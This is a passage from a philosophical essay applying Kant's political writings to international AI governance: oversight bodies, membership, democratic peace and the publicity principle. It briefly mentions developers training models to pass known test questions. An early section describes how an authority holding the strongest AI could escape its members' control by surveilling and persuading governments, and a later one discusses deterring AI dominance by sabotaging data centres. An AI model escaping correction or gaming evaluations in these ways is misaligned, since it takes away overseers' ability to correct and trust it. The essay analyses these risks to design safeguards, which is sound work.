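A single powerful government did the damage to both the trade court and UNESCO. Smaller members of an AI authority could not count on such action as a remedy, and they might even need protection from the country that took it. The United States, for example, disabled the trade court even though other members wanted to keep it.

### An authority that holds the strongest AI

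All these organisations relied on their members for money, staff, information and force, and members used that dependence to restrain them. An authority that inspected data centres or licensed chips would at first depend on its members in the same way. It might grow faster than most because it dealt with AI, but governments could still refuse to fund it or to appoint its judges.

An authority that held the strongest AI might not need its members. If they cut its budget, it could sell medical research or software. If they withdrew their experts, its AI could do the experts' work. If they planned to replace the director, the director could use the AI to read their messages and persuade undecided governments. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI already out-argued elite debaters. Countries that ran their ministries on the authority's systems could not leave it without shutting down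 their governments. No outside body could then correct the authority, so the weakest step of the drift argument would become true.

An AI authority's expert staff would also be harder to challenge than nuclear inspectors. When nuclear inspectors report enriched uranium, another laboratory can test the sample. If an AI authority reported that a rival's model was dangerous and only the authority's own AI could detect the danger, governments would be unable to check the report independently.

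Even such an authority would need data centres on some country's territory, running on that country's electricity, so the host could switch them off. But the host might hesitate if its own hospitals depended on the data centres, and copies of the AI might be running elsewhere. Such an authority therefore differs in kind from the historical cases, while one without advanced AI differs from them mainly in degree.

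### Safeguards

Kant separated the executive from the legislature to stop rulers from tailoring laws to particular people. A treaty could go further and give rule-making, inspection and enforcement to three different bodies. If inspectors wanted to examine political chatbots as well as training runs, an assembly would first have to change the rules, and another body would decide whether to punish anyone. This prevents one office from expanding its own mandate. The separation fails if the same governments control all three bodies, or if a powerful member ignores them. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, but the United States and its allies still invaded that month.

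A separate court would have to keep the bodies apart, although the European cases show that a court may widen the treaty it interprets. Courts can also keep an organisation to its subject. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons, because the organisation's remit covered their health effects but not their legality. An AI treaty could make such rulings more likely by stating that the authority has only the powers listed, and that the court must resolve doubts in favour of the members. Judges could still interpret the list broadly. Giving members a simple way to overrule them would help, but powerful members could use it to escape rulings they disliked.

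If several states shared control of chips, the authority's staff could not switch off a country's computers on their own. Suppose nine governments hold digital keys and a chip works only while enough of them keep renewing its licence. If the chip needs seven renewals, three governments can shut it down by refusing. If it needs only three, shutting it down takes seven refusals, but three friendly governments can keep a forbidden project running. Any setting that makes abuse harder also makes enforcement harder. The arrangement fails if most keyholders obey the same ally, or if someone steals the keys or learns to remove the locks.

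An expiry date means the authority's supporters have to win a vote to keep its powers, rather than its opponents having to win one to remove them. Cihon and colleagues recommend expiry dates, along with regular renegotiation, to keep institutions adaptable. But renewal can become a habit. In 2004 the Security Council set up a committee for two years to oversee its rules on weapons of mass destruction, and it has since extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

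Expiry can also help the governments that a power was meant to restrain. Russia used the renewal vote in 2017 to end an investigation that had blamed its ally, and within a year other governments had given the power to assign blame to another organisation. An AI authority's powers might likewise lapse just when one country most wanted to train a dangerous system. A treaty could reduce this risk by letting the oldest and narrowest limits continue while newer powers expire.

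A right to withdraw protects members only if they can realistically use it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require a departing country to hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and few governments would accept that once their economies ran on AI. But a country that left with its chips could build whatever the treaty forbade. One compromise, modeled on the Additional Protocol, is to apply each new power only to members that separately consent to it. A country could then reject later extensions and remain bound by the original limits on training, but dangerous projects would move to the countries that had refused.

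Public audits make any drift from the mandate visible while members can still reverse it. Auditors could publish how often the authority had used a chip lock, on what grounds and against whom, and courts outside the authority could act on complaints. The Security Council's sanctions list shows why outside review matters. The Council suspected Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, of supporting terrorism and had his assets frozen without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European measures against him because he had not been given a fair chance to reply. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review such complaints.

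No outside court could do this if the authority's own court were supreme everywhere. Audits also fail if the authority can keep its most important decisions secret, or if the auditors need the authority's AI to understand its records. Technical methods may help protect company secrets, since a chip could in principle prove that it had obeyed a limit without revealing what it had computed.

The strongest safeguard against drift is to forbid the authority from having its own advanced AI. It would then still depend on its members for money, experts and force, and this kind of dependence allowed governments to restrain earlier organisations. But the authority would be worse at judging other people's systems. It would have to borrow testing tools from companies or governments, which might hide what their own models can do. Several national institutes could test each model separately and compare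 results, so that the authority would not have to trust any single supplier.

The ban would be hardest to keep after a successful inspection. Suppose inspectors seize an illegal model that is better at hacking than any government's. The rules require them to delete it, but another secret project may be under way, and the seized model is the best tool for finding it. Members who are frightened enough may vote to keep it for thirty days and then for another thirty.

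## Can a Kantian federation include states that are not republics?

Member states can keep an AI authority in check only if they are willing to, so it matters which states belong. Kant's first definitive article requires every state to have a republican constitution, with an executive separate from a representative legislature. The second bases international right on a federation of "free states" (8:354). If "free" means republican, a Kantian body for AI would have to exclude China, but if it means only independent, China could join without changing its constitution.

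### What "free states" means

The American political scientist Michael Doyle popularized the restrictive reading in 1983. Doyle argued that Kant expected liberal states to form a growing "separate peace" among themselves while still fighting other states. The legal philosopher Tesón has argued since 1992 that a just international law must rest on an alliance of nations committed to individual freedom. Capps and Rivers also describe Kant's league as a confederation of republics.

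The best passage for the reading that only republics can join is 8:356, where a powerful republic becomes a "focus point" that other states can join. Kant says that a republic tends towards peace by its nature, which suggests that despotic members would weaken the federation. One can also argue from his definition of lawful freedom as obeying only laws to which one could have agreed (8:350, note). A despot's subjects have no say in their laws, so it seems odd to call their state free.

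Cavallar (2001), in *Kantian perspectives on democratic peace*, makes the fullest case that "free" means independent. Freedom is only one of the three principles of a republican constitution, alongside equality and a common legislation, so "free" and "republican" are not synonyms. Kant was careful with terms and could have written "republican states". At 8:356 he says that a republic starts the federation, but not that the states that join it must also be republics. In 1797 he wrote that members protect each other against outside attack and stay out of each other's internal disagreements. His historical model, the assembly at The Hague, heard complaints from royal courts as well as republics.

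Kleingeld points out a different ambiguity. "Free" could describe states that are under no binding international law, or states that are free in the way citizens are, under laws they share. She takes Kant to mean the first, since he goes on to describe a league with no power over its members. Neither sense concerns a state's domestic constitution.

Kant's tolerance of slow reform also supports the inclusive reading. He says that nobody can demand that a state give up its constitution, even a despotic one, while its neighbours might absorb the state (8:373). Meanwhile, a ruler may govern in a republican spirit, and the people may gradually become able to make their own laws. Cavallar connects this with a footnote in *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), where Kant says that a people with scattered territory may feel that only monarchy can preserve them among powerful neighbours. Kant was describing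 Prussia, which had exposed lands in the west and south and faced France, Austria and Russia.

If fear of neighbours keeps despots in power, a league that excludes them gives them a reason to stay as they are. Cavallar quotes Andrew Hurrell's remark that a federation that is not universal would "merely" rearrange the units within international anarchy. Hegel had similarly objected that a federation must create an enemy.

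The ban on forcible interference (8:346) does not show that the federation must admit states that are not republics. Caranti is right that it forbids virtuous states to use force to reform despotic ones, but a federation that rejects an applicant has not interfered with the applicant's constitution. The stronger evidence is that the league leaves its members' internal affairs alone and that Kant accepts that reform may take time. Together these suggest that every state has a duty to become a republic but does not have to be one to join.

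On Kleingeld's account, states should create a common authority with coercive powers only once they have all become republics and their citizens want to submit to it. An AI body that only arbitrates disputes or sends inspectors with its members' consent could therefore admit China now. A body that could force its members to obey would have to wait until they were all republics, because a despot cannot consent to it on behalf of people who have no vote.

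### Rawls's decent peoples

The American philosopher John Rawls takes a position between these two readings in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He admits both liberal peoples and those he calls decent. A decent people has no aggressive aims, and its laws secure basic human rights, including life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. It need not hold elections, but it must consult the groups that make up society, allow them to dissent and respond seriously when they do. Rawls invents an example, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office but people of other faiths may worship freely and take part in consultations.

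Rawls thinks liberal peoples should treat a decent people as an equal member in good standing and should not pressure it to become liberal. Tesón objects to this toleration, but Cavallar welcomes it and compares decent peoples with monarchies that Kant thought were governed in a republican spirit. Cavallar would exclude only regimes so murderous that they have ceased to be lawful states, though he concedes that this exception goes beyond Kant's texts.

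China would probably fail Rawls's test. Its censors remove much of the dissent that a decent government would have to answer, and in 2022 the UN human rights office reported that detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. Under Rawls's category, a coalition of democracies could admit some milder monarchies, but it would still leave out China, the state whose membership matters most for AI.

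### Why Kant expected republics to keep the peace

Kant argues at 8:351 that a republic's citizens have more reason than a despot to be cautious about war. They must agree to it, and they would have to fight in it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards, whereas a despot can go to war without giving up a single banquet or hunt. The citizens' caution therefore requires only common sense, and no particular virtue.

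The evidence supports a narrower claim, that democracies rarely fight wars with each other. According to Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), Dean Babst looked in 1964 at 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. But in 1989 Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found that democracies get into about as many conflicts as other states do, and that they start conflicts with non-democracies.

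Kant's argument does not predict this pattern. As Cavallar points out, none of the burdens of war that Kant lists depends on the enemy's constitution, so a republic's citizens should be as reluctant to fight a despotism as to fight another republic.

Researchers have therefore looked for an explanation in the relationship between two democracies. Bruce Russett suggested that they extend their habit of settling disputes peacefully to each other. John Owen argued that each side must see the other as liberal, which might explain why Britain and the United States fought in 1812. James Fearon argued that elected leaders suffer serious political damage when they back down from a public threat, so they make fewer empty threats and other governments can believe the ones they make.

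Some critics accept that democracies rarely fight each other but explain it differently. Christopher Layne studied four crises in which democracies nearly went to war with each other, including a dispute between Britain and the United States over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. He concluded that leaders held back because of power and interest, and he found little sign of respect for a fellow democracy. Erik Gartzke attributes the peace to economic development, open financial markets and shared commercial interests.

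Kosuke Imai and James Lo tested in 2021 how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the peace between democracies. It would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. If 2 percent of other pairs had it, 94 percent of democratic pairs would need it too. By this measure, the finding is five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. This result makes a single overlooked cause unlikely, but it doesn't show which feature of democracy keeps the peace, or that the feature will last.

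AI could remove part of Kant's reason for expecting republics to avoid war, which is that the citizens who must consent to a war also suffer from it. Caranti notes that citizens may find war more attractive once they have hired professionals to fight it, and that military contractors in Afghanistan and Iraq made this worse. If machines did the fighting, citizens would still pay taxes and might still suffer retaliation, but they would no longer have to weigh the deaths of their own soldiers. A republic that fought this way might be less cautious about war than the democracies in the historical data.

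### Whether democracies keep their promises

An AI agreement needs members that keep their word for decades, which is different from not fighting each other. Research is divided on whether democracies are better at this. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to break an alliance when war came. A year later, Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*. They argued that elections keep bringing in new majorities that may not want what the old ones promised.

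Beth Simmons's findings in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) may explain some of the disagreement. She studied governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad. Those with a strong rule of law at home were more likely to comply, but wider political participation did not make compliance more likely.

In 2018 a new American president abandoned the nuclear agreement his predecessor had made with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A democracy's promise to limit AI training would be safer if the legislature had passed it into law and courts could enforce it. If the president had merely announced it, the democracy might be a less reliable partner than an autocracy with a lasting interest in the deal.

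### A coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and slow its adversaries by denying them chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing.

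The case for a democratic coalition is that an autocracy that already censors its people might use a lead in AI to make its rule permanent and then extend it abroad. The coalition's members would at least have courts, elections and a free press at home, and they could object to each other's plans.

The physicist Max Tegmark replied within weeks, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), that the strategy assumes the winner can control what it builds. He argued that if nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, nobody can win a race to build it, whatever the constitution of the country that builds it first.

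Amodei has since paid more attention to the danger from democracies themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he still wants to deny China chips and arm democracies with AI, but he would forbid democracies to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. In his essays on pacing the frontier, published later that year, he calls for slower development but still worries about authoritarian powers. The lead has turned out to be short. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the public frontier, so a coalition would have little time to set terms.

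Kant would not object to most of the coalition's methods. States may choose their trading partners, and offering benefits to countries that reform is not forcible interference. The problem is the coalition's military superiority, since a country that changes its constitution because it cannot resist a stronger alliance has been compelled, even if the alliance never attacks. The coalition would also judge for itself when its adversaries had reformed enough, and they would have no court to appeal to.

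A closed state would have good reason to keep such a coalition's inspectors out, because inspectors who learned where its data centres were would also learn what to bomb. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had similarly used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications. The coalition would therefore have to rely on satellites, spies and records of chip sales until its adversaries gave in. It might know roughly how much computing power China had, but not whether a particular model was safe.

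### A body open to every state

The alternative is a body that admits any state willing to follow its rules. A dangerous model can do harm abroad whatever kind of government its developers live under, so common rules have to bind the states that can build such a model. Members could also bring complaints about each other to the body before turning to sanctions or sabotage.

China has argued for this kind of membership. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI whatever their social system, and opposes exclusive groups formed along ideological lines. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping poorer countries build their AI abilities. A year later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its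 likely headquarters.

These proposals fit the inclusive reading of "free states", since they treat independence as the only qualification for membership. They also suit China's interests. The rule against exclusive groups would give China an argument against American controls on chip exports, and a headquarters in Shanghai would give it influence over staff and agenda. China's action plan, published with the 2025 proposal, concentrates on shared infrastructure, standards and training, and does not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

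Without such access, a closed state can sign a treaty and then violate it in secret. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat. Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. A democracy can also run secret programmes, but it has journalists, opposition politicians and courts that may expose them.

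A universal body would therefore need more intrusive inspection than one limited to open societies. There is some hope of this, because closed states have accepted such inspection when the other side did the same. In 1987 the Soviet Union, still a one-party state, signed a treaty with the United States that abolished a whole class of missiles. Under the treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a factory in the Soviet town of Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

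Training runs are harder to count than missiles, so AI inspectors would need to see more than a factory gate. Besides monitoring chips, they might compare electricity use with declared work and interview engineers without a government official in the room. The interviews would be hardest in China, where an engineer who told a foreigner about a secret project could go to prison. An agreement might have to rely more on instruments in China and more on people's reports in the United States.

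Democracies would have to accept inspectors too, and they may not want to. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. If the United States kept a similar exception for its AI laboratories, China would demand the same one, and the AI treaty would exempt the most important sites in both countries.

### Who belongs to today's bodies

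No important AI body requires its members to be republics. The UN's scientific panel draws its experts from all regions, with at most two of any one nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Neither of the two leading AI powers signed the Paris Call, so it would not cover the largest projects even if all its members were republics.

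Even Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on chips and minerals, chooses its members for reasons other than their constitutions. It began in December 2025 mainly with democracies such as Japan, South Korea and Australia. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies without competitive national elections for their rulers, joined the next month. Both have money, energy and plans for huge data centres, which evidently mattered more.

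Admitting only republics would exclude China, Russia and the Gulf monarchies. This would do no harm for some purposes, such as sharing secret test results or agreeing on limits to police use of AI, which democracies could do on their own. But a limit on dangerous training would fail if China stayed outside it, and a country without a vote on the rules has less reason to follow them. Kant expected the federation to grow "through several such associations" (8:356), so a small group of democracies and a wider inspection body could exist side by side, as long as the small group did not claim to make law for the wider one.

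Some people also doubt that China could ever meet a republican condition. *Conceptualizing China Within the Kantian Peace* (Suri, 2013) traces to Kant's own time the view that his plan for peace suits only "Europeanized" nations. Kant's theory gives this view little support, since he thought even intelligent devils could set up a good state. Taiwan, which became a democracy in the 1990s, is a strong counterexample.

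### Whether today's democracies would qualify

Kant set a demanding standard for republics and did not think Britain met it. In *The Contest of Faculties* he calls a monarch absolute if his word alone is enough to start a war, and points out that the British king had fought many wars without asking the people (7:90). Parliament was supposed to restrain the king, but he could win over its members with offices and favours.

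Modern Britain has a representative parliament, but the government normally controls a majority in it, so the same few people propose the laws and carry them out. Ministers are still allowed to go to war without a parliamentary vote, but they have usually sought one since 2003, and in 2013 the House of Commons stopped them from bombing Syria.

The United States separates its executive from its legislature more clearly, yet Congress last declared war in 1942. It has authorised some later wars without declaring them, but presidents of both parties have attacked countries without its approval, including Libya in 2011 and Iran in 2025. A president who could order AI systems to attack, without sending troops or requesting new money, would need Congress even less.

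Powerful republics are also reluctant to accept a common judge. *Kant's Treatise on Peace as a Draft for an International Peace Order* (Diehl, 2025) groups the United States with China and Russia as powers that recognise no international court when their interests conflict. The United States once accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, with reservations, but withdrew its acceptance in 1985 after Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels.

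Despite these failings, Britain and the United States are not despotisms like the ones Kant feared, because their citizens can remove a government and their courts can overrule it. Cavallar treats Kant's republic as an ideal that real states approach by degrees, and both countries are far closer to it than China is. But if the difference is one of degree, an AI body that admitted only republics would have to decide how close to the ideal a state must be to join. The founding members would set that standard, presumably one they already met.

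## Kant's publicity principle and secret AI strategies

Citizens and foreign governments can object only to plans they know about. Kant ends *Toward Perpetual Peace* with a test for plans that rulers keep secret. The test's negative formula is that "all actions that affect the rights of other human beings" are unjust if their maxims are "incompatible with publicity" (8:381). A maxim is the policy behind an action, including its purpose.

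Anyone can apply the test by imagining that they announce the maxim in advance and asking whether the plan could still work. Suppose a mayor means to buy farmland cheaply, knowing that the council will soon build a railway station there. If the mayor told the farmers this, they would refuse to sell at the old price, so the plan fails the test. *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations* (Novak, 2025) reports a simpler version from David Luban, an American legal philosopher, who asks whether you could still get away with something if people knew what you were doing and why.

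Kant thinks that if a plan would fail once made public because everyone would oppose it, the failure reveals injustice. When we can foresee this opposition without knowing anything particular about the people, he thinks the only explanation is that the plan threatens all of them with injustice. He offers no proof and compares the principle to an axiom.

Kant later adds an affirmative formula: maxims that "require publicity (in order that they not miss their aim)" agree with both right and politics (8:386). A voluntary vaccination campaign, for instance, fails unless people hear about it and trust it. Kant reasons that a policy that depends on removing the public's distrust must suit the public's aims and respect its rights. He put off a fuller explanation, and Novak notes that he never gave one.

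### Promises, rising powers and small neighbours

Kant applies the negative formula to three questions about how states may treat each other (8:383–384). One is whether a ruler may break a promise to another state when keeping it would harm the ruler's own country. The ruler might claim to be two persons, a sovereign who made the promise and answers to nobody, and an official who answers to the country and can therefore cancel the promise. A ruler who announced this policy would have no partners left, because other states would stay away or unite in resistance.

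Kant then asks whether weaker states may attack a neighbour that has grown formidable but has not yet harmed anyone. If they announced that policy, they would bring on the evil they feared, because the stronger power would strike first and their alliance would be a "feeble reed" against an opponent who knew how to divide them.

This argument covers only attacks by the weak on the strong. If a dominant power announced that it would bomb any country that began to catch up, the others might stay behind out of fear, and the maxim would pass the publicity test. But Kant also objects to such attacks, calling it a trick of dishonest politics to invent evil aims for others, or to treat their probable rise to dominance as a legal ground for undermining peaceful states (8:385).

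Two years later, Kant seems to take the opposite view. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797, 6:346), he writes that in a state of nature, a neighbour's menacing growth through new territory wrongs weaker states even before the neighbour acts against them, and that they may attack it. The two passages are consistent if the publicity test applies only between states that have already agreed to keep the peace, as Kant suggests at 8:383. Whether a state may strike a rival's AI project would then depend partly on whether the two had such an agreement. Even if they had none, the 1797 passage does not clearly cover a country that grows strong through research instead of conquest.

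The third question concerns a large state that wants to absorb a small one because the small state cuts its territory in two. If the large state announced this plan, small states would form an alliance early, or other great powers would fight over the small state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Publicity* (2005) objects that a large state sometimes knows that nobody will intervene. Announcing the plan would not stop it then, yet absorbing a small state surely does not become more just as that state becomes more isolated.

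A state can also hide its real policy behind a treaty. Under the first preliminary article (8:343–344), a peace settlement is invalid if a party secretly reserves an issue for a future war. Two exhausted enemies might sign while each keeps quiet about an old claim to a province. Kant argues that they have agreed only to a ceasefire, because peace means the end of all hostilities, and a real settlement cancels every existing ground for war, including those the parties have not yet noticed. A government that signed a limit on AI training while hoarding chips for the day it could safely break the limit would be making the same kind of reservation, and nobody would sign with it if it admitted this.

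### What passing and failing show

A maxim that survives publicity may still be unjust, because "whoever has decisive authority need not make a secret of his maxims" (8:385). In discussing rebellion, Kant argues that people founding a state cannot announce that they will use force against its head in certain cases, because the state would then have no real head. But a ruler with irresistible power can safely announce that he will execute the leaders of any revolt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, on this line of argument, the stronger a despot is, the more maxims pass the publicity test.

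The same problem arises with a decisive advantage in AI. Suppose a government plans to dictate its neighbours' laws. While its lead is small, it must hide the plan, because the neighbours could still stop selling it the machines it needs to make chips. Once its lead is decisive, it can announce the plan openly. Its maxim now passes the publicity test, but only because the neighbours can no longer resist. The test is therefore most useful before one power gains a decisive lead.

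The Kant scholar K. R. Davis, whom Novak discusses, argues that the relevant public is an ideal one made up of rational, disinterested people. This avoids the result above, because such people would reject the plan however strong the government was. But the test then becomes whether reasonable people could accept the policy, rather than whether making it public would defeat it. That is close to the test for laws that Kant had already proposed in *Theory and Practice*. Davis's reading also fits Kant's examples poorly, since they concern real states that flee, form alliances and strike first.

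Failing the test does not always show wrongdoing either. A family that hides refugees from a murderous police force cannot tell the police about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban suggests that a plan that would defeat itself if made public is a sign of injustice only if people would resist it at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The farmers have such grounds for refusing the mayor's price, and the police have none. This seems right, but it makes the test less independent than Kant hoped, because people applying it must already know which objections are fair.

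Kant also assumes that ordinary citizens can think about politics without guidance. Luban's chapter *The Publicity Principle* (1996) contrasts this confidence with the older view of Plato and Machiavelli that governments need to lie. An official who expects the public to panic about AI or misunderstand it shares the older view.

The affirmative formula also has a gap. A gang that sells "protection" to shopkeepers has to tell them what will happen if they refuse to pay. Its policy requires publicity, so a literal reading of the formula would make extortion right. Kant's explanation excludes the gang because it covers policies that need publicity to overcome distrust, while the gang relies on fear. Novak reports a similar reading by Allen Wood, who thinks a policy of the kind Kant means must be public to win people's support because it serves ends they all share.

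### Secret policies and secret details

If police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the mafiosi would hide, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The police can publish their policy of raiding criminals by surprise with a court warrant, and keep the date secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that the result of the publicity test depends on how precisely one states the maxim. A maxim that includes every detail will often fail, while one as vague as "serve the national interest" will nearly always pass. Kant does not say how precise a maxim should be.

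A public description of a policy could reasonably include whatever people need to judge how the policy treats them, such as its purpose, the people it affects and the conditions under which officials may act. It can usually leave out dates, locations and technical designs. American agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a document exists, because confirming it would reveal the secret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is acceptable in principle if people have publicly debated the permitted grounds for refusal and someone checks how agencies use them.

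Diplomats rely on the same distinction. Novak argues that negotiators may bargain in private because they could announce their maxim, "make acceptable concessions to reach an agreement". James Madison thought that the convention that wrote the US constitution would probably have failed if it had met in public, since delegates would have been reluctant to back down. Novak concedes that secrecy can also hide corrupt concessions. The finished agreement, however, should be public, because people cannot discuss whether a deal is good without knowing its terms and the reasons for it. The Treaty of Versailles already required states to publish their treaties.

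Some scholars think Kant requires very little openness in practice. Novak reports that, as Davis and Brian Kogelmann read Kant, a law must be capable of publicity, but officials need not make their decisions in public. Luban replies that officials who expect publicity are more likely to choose policies that could survive it.

### A hidden national project

If a government secretly builds AI systems to gain a decisive advantage before anyone can react, its policy fails Kant's publicity test. If it announced the policy, rivals would steal the work or attack the data centres, and worried allies might stop supplying parts.

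Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict such a reaction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that anyone pursuing a crash programme for superintelligence assumes rivals would accept lasting domination while they could still act to prevent it.

Governments can openly discuss a race to develop AI. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China publicly recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI at least as capable as people at all mental work. Publishing the proposal did not defeat it, but the commission proposed winning a race and did not announce a plan to rule the countries that lost.

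The government could defend its secrecy by citing the original Manhattan Project. The United States could hardly have told Nazi Germany about it, and on Luban's version of the test, German resistance would not have counted. This is a serious reply if only aggressors would resist. But a decisive advantage would also put neutral countries at its holder's mercy, which gives them fair grounds to object. A government that merely wanted to avoid domination could say so, offer to stop if its rivals stopped, and hide only its designs and sites.

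Secrecy also keeps a republic's own institutions out of the decision. Most members of Congress who voted to fund the Manhattan Project did not know what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945. A secret AI project could likewise keep a legislature from learning about a system until it was finished.

### A declared policy of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might start by covertly sabotaging a rival's training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data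 centres far from cities.

In Kant's example, announcing a preventive attack defeats it, but a policy of threatening to sabotage data centres must be announced to deter anyone. A large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage, so even a weaker state can make the threat credible. The general policy therefore passes the negative formula, and the saboteurs' methods count as details that they may keep secret. But if the threat led states to bury their data centres or spread the work across many small sites, announcing it would begin to undermine it. Whether the policy passes would then depend on engineering, which has little to do with whether sabotage is right.

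At least as Kant explains it, the affirmative formula doesn't support the policy either, because the threat works through fear. The policy's defenders can reply that they are unlike the gang, since each state accepts the same threat against itself. A small, peaceful country might welcome the rule that anyone who tries to dominate the rest can expect the others to stop them. The 1797 passage also supports their case, because the leading AI powers have no common body that could settle such a dispute.

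When states act in self-defence without a common judge, a frightened government could easily treat a rival's probable lead in AI as proof of hostile aims, which is the trick Kant condemned. Declared sabotage is defensible at most as a stopgap, and only if the state is willing to put its evidence before an impartial judge when there is time.

### Testing rules that the public cannot read

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the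 administration would not release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

Some of the secrecy around such testing is easy to justify, because developers who knew the exact questions could train their models to answer them. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a group of federal agencies called TRAINS has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use. But the government can describe its methods without revealing the questions. In an earlier comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, a federal testing centre used nine public benchmarks and an internal test of whether a model could move software tools from one programming language to another.

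The framework's terms matter because they would show which developers must take part, what counts as a dangerous result and what the government may do about it. The refusal to publish them does not prove that they are unjust, because a secret maxim might still pass the publicity test, and outsiders cannot apply the test to a policy they have not seen. But Kant understands public right as a body of published laws, so if the framework works as a licensing system, the government should publish its terms.

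Officials who worry that publication would expose trade secrets or show foreign spies which weaknesses concern the government could remove the sensitive passages and publish the rest. The companies already know what they agreed to, but the agreements also affect others. A small developer needs to know when the rules will apply to it, and a hospital abroad needs to know whether its AI supplier might have to withdraw a model overnight.

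### Confidential inspections

Inspectors under an AI treaty would learn things that members have good reason to hide, such as how a laboratory protects its models from thieves. But the policy of keeping these things secret can itself be public. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has an annex on how its inspectorate must protect members' confidential information, and every government can read it before joining.

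An AI treaty with a similar annex would pass the negative formula, and it is more likely than deterrence by sabotage to pass the affirmative one. Governments would open their laboratories only if they knew and trusted the confidentiality rule, so the rule would need publicity to work.

The strongest objection to keeping the evidence confidential is that if the inspectors cleared a country, outsiders would have to take their word for it. Inspectors might also pass data to one member's spies. Their real maxim would then differ from the published one and would fail as soon as anyone stated it. Teams drawn from rival countries would reduce both dangers, because each inspector could contradict the others. The inspectorate should also publish its conclusions and the general reasons for them. With those conditions, the case for confidentiality is stronger than the objection.

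### Knowledge too dangerous to publish

Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages, so a weakness in a common method could expose millions of people. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

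Such secrecy could serve two very different policies. One is to hide a weakness until people can protect themselves, and then publish it. Security researchers already follow this policy openly. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it in public. The other is to hide a weakness to read other people's messages. This policy fails the test because those people would change their encryption as soon as they heard about it.

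The National Security Agency has reasons both to reveal software flaws and to keep them secret, since it protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could exploit it. Hackers published the agency's tool for doing so in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack, which used the tool, disrupted hospitals across England. Later that year the US government published the rules its agencies use to decide whether to reveal a flaw or keep it secret. Publishing the rules let people debate the policy without disclosing the flaws themselves.

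A weakness in a cryptographic method may need to stay secret longer than one in a single program, because thousands of organisations have to replace the method. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If so, secrecy gives organisations time to repair the damage but cannot be permanent.

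A world AI authority that could stop research everywhere might keep a discovery secret for much longer. This would be an advantage if the discovery were a way to make a pathogen with no known defence. The authority could openly announce that it would never publish such recipes, and most people would have no reason to resist. But by stopping research everywhere, the authority would also silence the foreign researchers who might otherwise reveal that it was hiding a weakness to exploit it.

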